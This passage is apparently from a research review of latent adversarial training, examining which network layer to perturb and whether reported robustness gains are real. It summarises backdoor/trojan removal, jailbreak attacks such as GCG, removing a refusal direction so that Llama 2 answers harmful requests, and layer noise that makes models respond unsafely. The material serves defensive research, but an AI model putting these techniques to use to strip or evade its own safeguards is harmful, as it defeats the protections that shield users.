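All these experiments compare SMAAT with methods that differ from it in more than the layer they perturb. To test the theory more closely, Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on Yelp with the perturbation at layer 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11 or 12. They used three PGD steps and five epochs each time, and tested the models with TextFooler. Robust accuracy rose with the depth of the perturbed layer, as the theory predicts for a model whose intrinsic dimension falls with depth.

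Clean accuracy was about the same whichever layer was perturbed, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. If on-manifold examples improve accuracy and are more common in BERT's early layers, perturbing those layers should give the highest clean accuracy.

Altinisik and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer experiment to LLaMA-2 and the image network VGG in the slides for their 2025 conference presentation. They conclude that perturbing lower-dimensional layers gives better robustness, while perturbing higher-dimensional ones gives better generalisation. In the 2024 measurements, normalised intrinsic dimension rises with depth in both models. Their conclusion therefore implies that early layers are better to perturb for robustness in LLaMA-2 and VGG, whereas in BERT the later layers are better.

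In a similar but simpler experiment in the 2024 version, Altinisik and colleagues perturbed only the last layer of ViT, an image transformer, on CIFAR-10, and of LLaMA-2 on SST-2, a sentiment task. In both models, robust accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training. So perturbing the last layer does not help every network, and the theory predicts that it won't help those whose last layer has a high normalised dimension.

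### Depth and dimension change together

Within BERT, intrinsic dimension falls steadily with depth, and robust accuracy rises as the perturbed layer gets deeper. Anything else that changes steadily with depth would fit the results equally well. If dimension falls and robustness rises at every step, their rank correlation is −1 whether or not one causes the other. Robustness then has the same rank correlation with the number of layers above the perturbation.

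One such alternative is that late perturbations resemble real attacks more closely. According to earlier work cited in *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), adversarial perturbations often leave early-layer features largely intact but change deeper ones sharply. If replacing words does the same in BERT, perturbing an early layer trains the model on large changes where real attacks cause only small ones. Large changes would be realistic in a late layer, so training on them would prepare the model better, regardless of intrinsic dimension.

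The perturbation budget, ε, is another possible explanation. The same ε can have very different effects in different layers, because the layers above may amplify or damp an early perturbation. The share of the model that was retrained may also have varied. If Altinisik and colleagues froze everything below the perturbation, as they did in their main experiments, perturbing layer 0 retrained almost the whole model, while perturbing layer 12 retrained only the head.

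The results for LLaMA-2 and VGG are evidence against the simplest alternative, that perturbing a later layer is always better. They support the dimension account, which predicts the direction of the trend in three architectures. But depth and dimension change together in those models too, so the evidence is closer to three observations, one trend per architecture, than to one for every layer tested.

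The attacks on ViT and BERT also differ. An attack on an image's pixels can move its last-layer representation so far into the wrong class's cluster that adjusting the head can't correct the error. An attack that replaces a tenth of the words in a review, while preserving its meaning, may move the representation only just across the decision boundary. Adjusting the head could then help BERT but not ViT, even if their last layers had the same intrinsic dimension.

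This explanation works less well for LLaMA-2 because SST-2 is also a text task. But Altinisik and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 differently, using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to the model's layers. If they placed these matrices below the last layer, training could have weakened the perturbations by enlarging LLaMA-2's representations, which can't happen with a frozen encoder.

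An experiment could separate the effects of depth and dimension by using a model whose intrinsic dimension rises and then falls across its layers, as Huang and colleagues found for DINOv2 and CLIP. If dimension determines robustness, perturbing the middle layers should give less robustness than perturbing layers near either end. If depth determines it, robustness should rise or fall steadily from the first layer to the last. The experiment would need to scale the perturbation budget to each layer and train the same weights in every run.

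### Did high confidence obstruct the attacks?

A model can also appear robust because an attack fails to find the model's errors. Some attacks rank words by their effect on the predicted probability, so extreme confidence could cause this by hiding which words matter.

For example, a two-class model might give a positive review a score of 4, which corresponds to a 98.2% probability of "positive". Deleting "wonderful" lowers the score to 1 and the probability to 73.1%, while deleting "the" lowers them only to 3.9 and 98.0%, so the attack replaces "wonderful" first. If all the model's scores are multiplied by 20, the three scores become 80, 20 and 78, and all three probabilities round to exactly 1. The model classifies every text as before, but neither deletion changes the rounded probability, so the attack may use up its limited number of replacements on words like "the".

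Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that overconfidence can make language classifiers look more robust than they are. An attacker can undo the effect by dividing the classifier's scores by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. In the example, a temperature of 20 would restore the original probabilities.

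Altinisik and colleagues don't report their models' confidence, but several of their settings and results make this explanation plausible. They trained the heads with a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 times the rate they used to fine-tune RoBERTa on Yelp. They don't name the optimiser. If it was Adam, a common choice for these models, the first update would change each weight by about 0.1. With 768 coordinates of around 1 in size, that update could change a score by as much as 77. Plain gradient descent would raise confidence much more slowly, because its updates shrink as the loss falls.

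Rescaling the scores would also leave clean accuracy unchanged, and SMAAT hardly changed it. For BERT on IMDB and Yelp and for the RoBERTa filter on HH-RLHF, clean accuracy matched ordinary training to one decimal place, while robust accuracy rose by 59, 68 and 97 points respectively. A better decision boundary could produce the same result if it moved only through the empty space between the classes. But with a frozen encoder, shifting a flat boundary away from the positive reviews moves it closer to the negative ones. To protect both classes, training would have to rotate the boundary to suit the attacker's word changes, and the Euclidean budget does not favor such a rotation.

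The gains also show no clear relation to the perturbation budget. Among the six text classifiers, RoBERTa on IMDB had the smallest budget, ε = 0.03, and the largest gain in robust accuracy, 69.1 points. For the safety filters, SMAAT's budgets were at most 0.001. Even if every coordinate of a representation could change by that much, the perturbation would be at most about a thousandth of the representation's length, assuming coordinates around 1 in size. Training against such a small perturbation is almost the same as ordinary training, yet robust accuracy on AdvBench rose from 0% to nearly 100%. The additional training, greater confidence or a shift towards labelling prompts as harmful seems a more likely cause than the perturbation.

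High confidence could also obstruct GCG, which uses gradients to propose changes to the added string, then keeps the candidate with the lowest loss for the attacker. If that loss depends on a probability that rounds to the same value for every candidate, the choice becomes arbitrary.

Rounding is less likely to explain the retrieval results. Retrieval depends on which passages are most similar to a question, so multiplying all the similarities by the same factor doesn't change which passages are retrieved. Similarities also have no upper limit at which different values round to the same number, as probabilities do at 1. The gains on AdvGLUE don't depend on obstructing an attack's search, because its texts are fixed. These results suggest that SMAAT provides some real robustness, even if the gains under word replacement are exaggerated.

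An adaptive attack, one designed against a particular defence, could show how much of the gain under word replacement is real. Altinisik and colleagues list adaptive attacks among those they consider, but the 2024 version of their paper reports no results under that name. Athalye and colleagues showed why such a test matters when they defeated the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality.

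One could check the BERT classifiers' robustness without a new search. TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 92.2% to 5.8%, so it found altered texts that fooled the model for 864 of the 1,000 reviews. SMAAT used the same frozen encoder, so one could test the SMAAT-trained head on these 864 texts. TextFooler left that head with 77.9% accuracy. If this figure reflects real robustness, the head should classify about 720 or more of the altered texts correctly. If it gets most of them wrong, TextFooler missed many of the head's errors.

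## How do other methods choose the layer to perturb?

Some researchers have chosen layers to save computation. Others have chosen them by trial and error or by measuring where a perturbation does the most damage. These methods do not use intrinsic dimension, so checking whether the dimension rule would select the same layers often requires using dimension estimates for similar models.

### Saving computation at the first layer

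Early work on image classifiers assumed that the attack perturbs the pixels, and looked for ways to reduce the computation needed to search for a perturbation. *You Only Propagate Once* (YOPO, 2019) relies on the fact that a change in the pixels can affect the loss only through the first layer. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes YOPO as confining the inner loop of the attack to that layer.

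The chain rule splits the gradient that PGD needs into two factors:

$$\nabla_x\,\ell=J_1(x)^{\top}p$$

Here p is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output, and J₁ is the derivative of that output with respect to the pixels. Computing p takes a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, but J₁ involves only one layer. YOPO therefore keeps p fixed for several steps and recomputes only J₁. For example, computing p three times and taking five steps after each computation moves the image 15 times, with little more computation than three PGD steps. The steps are less accurate because p goes out of date as the image moves.

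Altinisik and colleagues also select the first layer for image models, but for a different reason. YOPO reduces computation regardless of the data's dimension. The same technique would work for a perturbation at any layer, because the perturbation affects the loss only through the next layer. YOPO therefore gives no reason to perturb one layer rather than another. It could complement the dimension rule in image models, where SMAAT alone saves no computation.

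### Choosing a layer by trial

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, wanted to protect models against failures that developers don't know about. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a hidden trigger. They perturbed the inner layers, although the attacker they had in mind cannot reach them. They did so because a network represents concepts there in a more compressed and abstract form, so a small change might produce a failure for which nobody has found an input. They count it as an advantage that some internal states do not correspond to any real input, because the search can then cover failures that a search over inputs would miss.

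These reasons favour inner layers in general, but they do not single one out. Casper and colleagues tried different layers and kept those that gave high clean and robust performance. In two of three networks, their choice was far from the layer that the dimension rule selects in similar models:

| Network | Task | Layer chosen by trial | Dimension rule in similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | Classifying ImageNet photographs | After the residual blocks, near the output | First layer |
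| DeBERTa-v3-large (encoder) | Detecting descriptions of injuries | 3 of 24 | Last layer |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (decoder) | Generating text | 4 of 32 | First layer |

On ResNet-50, latent training increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 unfamiliar attacks and for trojans triggered by a patch in the image. For trojans triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. PGD was deliberately left out of the 18 attacks, so the result does not contradict the advice to perturb the first layer for resistance to small pixel changes. Perturbing a late layer may protect against different attacks than perturbing the first.

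The DeBERTa result is a more direct conflict because DeBERTa, like BERT and RoBERTa, is an encoder trained to classify texts. But latent training beat perturbing the word embeddings by only about 1% on the same kind of measure, so the preference for layer 3 may rest on small differences. Settling the matter would require estimating DeBERTa's intrinsic dimension at each layer and comparing layer 3 with the last layer under the same training.

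In the Llama experiments, the rival method perturbed the embeddings, which the dimension rule recommends for decoders. Neither this nor perturbing layer 4 was clearly better. On one dataset, perturbing layer 4 was better at making the model forget harmful text but worse at removing trojans. On the other, it was about equal at forgetting and better at removing the same trojans. Some runs of each method strengthened the trojans.

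Altinisik and colleagues measured projection errors in LLaMA-2-7b that peak in an early layer after the first. Layer 4 may fit these errors better than it fits m/d, and it is also consistent with their layer-by-layer experiment on LLaMA-2. Casper and colleagues add that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer, and that they know no principled way to set the perturbation budget.

### Four layers and a chosen target

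In the untargeted training described so far, the attack pushes a model away from the right answer in any direction that raises the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target instead. A revised version (2025) appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. If x is a harmful request, ỹ a harmful answer and y a refusal, the attack and the training step are

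$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),\qquad \min_{\theta}\ \ell\big(f_2(f_1(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$$

The attack optimizes the perturbation to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, and training then teaches the model to refuse despite it. In the reported tests, untargeted training did about as well as this targeted version against some attacks and much worse against others.

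Sheshadri and colleagues also chose layers by trial. Perturbing several layers, each with its own budget, usually worked better than perturbing one, and they settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. In models with 32 layers, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to strengthen refusals and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors. When they added perturbations to a method for unlearning dangerous knowledge, perturbing just before the layer that method acts on worked best.

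To strengthen refusals in Llama-3-8B, they perturbed the embeddings as well as the four inner layers. The average success rate of five attacks fell from 7.2% after ordinary refusal training to 2.2%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. The training took nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, it took less than 1/700 as many passes as a rival method that searches for attack text during training, and its results were at least as good on all but one measure. The automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successful, so the true success rates may be lower.

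The backdoor experiments better isolate the effect of perturbing the inner layers, because they did not perturb the embeddings. A separate model scored how safe the answers were when the trigger was present. For one of five backdoors, the score was −12.9 at the start, −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, and 2.7 when that training included latent perturbations. The latent perturbations lowered the MMLU score by less than one point.

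Latent adversarial training may reduce general ability more in other settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) retrained four models with it and compared it with their own method, which adjusts the representations in a middle layer at run time. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety on three of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but the latently trained model did markedly worse on a combined measure of knowledge, instruction following and fluency, despite having about twice as much training data.

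The dimension rule would select only the first layer in a decoder like these, so it does not explain why adding layers 24 and 30 should help. If a low m/d makes a layer worth perturbing, the late layers should contribute little. One could test this by perturbing each of the four layers alone, with a budget scaled to that layer's representations, and comparing the results with the layers' intrinsic dimensions.

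### How perturbing layer 4 changes refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined how such training affects a model's internal representations. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the released chat model, one trained with perturbed embeddings, and one trained with perturbations at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they computed the difference between the two representations at layer 14, then found the main directions of these differences.

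Abbas and colleagues report that the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the model trained at layer 4, compared with 54% in the released model and 49% in the one trained with perturbed embeddings. They had expected the layer 4 perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, but the perturbations concentrated it.

This concentration can be a weakness. For each model, the researchers computed the average difference between its representations of harmful and harmless requests, then removed that direction from its representations as it answered 520 harmful requests. The released model still refused 20.4% of them, the model trained at layer 4 refused 16.9%, and the one trained with perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two may be chance, since their confidence intervals overlap. The direction taken from the layer-4 model was the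 most damaging to all three models.

In this test, perturbing the embeddings, which the dimension rule would select, worked better. But the test removes a whole direction from every layer, which requires access to the model's internals and has no perturbation budget, so it is weak evidence about resistance to altered prompts. The changed geometry is more relevant to the rule. Training at layer 4 altered how the representations vary ten layers later, which suggests that estimates of intrinsic dimension made before training can go out of date. However, Abbas and colleagues measured only the linear spread of the differences. Estimating the intrinsic dimension of each layer in all three models would show whether the ranking of layers had changed.

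### Measured fragility

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured directly which layers are easy to disrupt. They added random noise to one layer while a model answered 100 harmful requests, and repeated this for every layer. A layer's fragility is the share of requests that the disrupted model answers unsafely.

Their formula makes large changes to the representation, although they call the changes minor. It rescales the noise to have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as the representation. A list of d numbers with that mean and standard deviation has a squared length of d(μ² + σ²), so the noise is exactly as long as the representation.

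In Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), the developer collects cases where such noise turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. The developer then trains the model to give the original safe answer while similar noise perturbs the layer where the attack worked. LAPT is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because the noise is random rather than the worst case found by a search. After 20 training steps, Gu and colleagues averaged the new weights with the original ones, keeping as much of the change as possible without losing more than five points on a test of common sense.

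| Model (number of layers) | Most fragile layer before training | Highest attack success in any layer, before → after | Accuracy on maths problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28) | 9 | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | 14 | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32) | 17 | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base (28) | 17 | 33% → 20% | 39% → 34% |
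| Llama-3.1-8B-Base (32) | 23 | 40% → 20% | 41% → 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base (28) | 27 | 44% → 25% | 65% → 62% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved least, probably because the averaging kept only 10% of the change in its weights, compared with 50% for the other two instruction-tuned models. The benefit also varied on harmful requests without added noise. On one such test, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 62.8% to 15.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct but only from 37.1% to 33.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

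The fragility measurements are rough. The highest success rate in any layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% and 65% with three random seeds, and the language model that judged the answers agreed with human annotators on 79% of a sample. A layer might therefore rank as the most fragile partly by chance. Testing whether fragility is a good criterion would also require training at the less fragile layers and comparing the results.

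In all six models, the most fragile layer is in the middle of the network or later, but the dimension rule selects the first layer in the decoders that Altinisik and colleagues measured. Comparing the two directly would require estimating m/d in the Llama 3 and Qwen models. Even then, dimension could hardly explain the differences in fragility if random noise is almost entirely off-manifold in every layer.

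### The largest change in loss

Li (2026), in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning*, proposed choosing the layer where a perturbation changes the loss most:

$$l^{*}=\arg\max_{l}\ \sum_{c}\left|\,\bar\ell_c(\text{perturbed at layer } l)-\bar\ell_c(\text{unperturbed})\,\right|$$

The bar denotes the average loss over the training examples of class c. All examples of a class receive the same perturbation. A three-step PGD search raises the loss for classes that the network classifies poorly, as in adversarial training, and lowers it for classes that the network already classifies well.

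In the main experiments on balanced data, Li instead fixed the layer in advance, reasoning that a middle-to-deep layer represents meaningful features but leaves some of the network to process the perturbation. In ResNet-110, an image classifier, perturbing the output of the third stage gave the lowest error. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this reduced the error from 24.6% to 21.9%, compared with 22.7% for a similar method that perturbs the final class scores. Training took about 18% longer. Perturbing several layers reduced the error only slightly further and required about 2.5 times as much computation, a less favourable result than Sheshadri and colleagues found for language models.

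These figures measure clean accuracy, and Li did not test the networks under attack. They also do not show whether the loss-change criterion would select the third stage. The selection depends partly on each layer's budget, which Li multiplies by 0.7 for every step away from the output. A layer three steps further from the output gets about a third of the budget, which favours deeper layers.

For ResNet-110, whether the dimension rule agrees depends on how much the intrinsic dimension m falls between stages. In the standard version for small images, the first stage outputs 16,384 numbers and the third 4,096, so the third has a lower m/d only if its m is less than a quarter as large. If the rule uses m alone, any decrease from the first stage to the third is enough. Li gives no estimates of m, so we can't tell whether the rule agrees. If the theory of on-manifold examples is right, the best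 layer for clean accuracy should be one where m/d is high, so disagreement with SMAAT's choice would not count against the theory.

### Choosing directions instead of a layer

Johnson and Rim's method leaves the choice of layer aside and restricts the directions of the perturbation. It applies to networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. For any given list of numbers z, one can write this operation as

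$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^{\top})\,z$$

where v is a vector of length 1 that points along z − |z|. If z = (3, −4), then |z| = (3, 4), the difference is (0, −8), and v = (0, −1). The formula removes the second coordinate and leaves (3, 0), as a ReLU does.

Johnson and Rim make this substitution at every ReLU layer and multiply out the result, which they call a low-rank Householder expansion. The expansion splits the network into a fixed linear part and a part that depends on the input. The input-dependent part responds to at most as many independent input directions as there are ReLU layers. The forward pass provides the numbers needed to compute these directions, so the method doesn't need a gradient with respect to the input.

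They tested the idea on a classifier of MNIST digits. After they rewrote its pooling layers with ReLUs, the expansion gave seven directions in a 784-dimensional space. A strong combination of attacks, limited to perturbations of 10% of each image's Euclidean length, succeeded on 28.0% of the images. Removing the seven directions from the perturbations reduced this to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

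For training, Johnson and Rim replaced the PGD search with a penalty that discourages the network from letting the corresponding changes in its output alter the predicted class. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. With a budget of 2% of the image's length, robust accuracy was 98.97% with the penalty, 99.02% with the 40-step method and 98.63% without any defence. With a budget of 15%, the corresponding accuracies were 60.3%, 76.0% and 17.5%.

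The near-tie at 2% is weak evidence, because even the undefended network is hardly vulnerable at that budget and the two defences differ by only five images in 10,000. Johnson and Rim also picked their network as the best of 25 runs. The method compares less well at larger budgets because the expansion describes the network only close to the original image. Johnson and Rim tested the method on no other dataset and do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

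The dimension rule would also perturb the input of this network, but the two approaches differ in which directions they treat as important. Seven of the 784 directions contain, on average, only 0.9% of the squared length of a random perturbation, yet removing them undid about two thirds of the successful attacks. Much of an attack's success therefore depends on how strongly the network responds to each direction, which m/d does not measure. The seven directions may lie mostly off the manifold of digits, and measuring their projection error would show whether they do.
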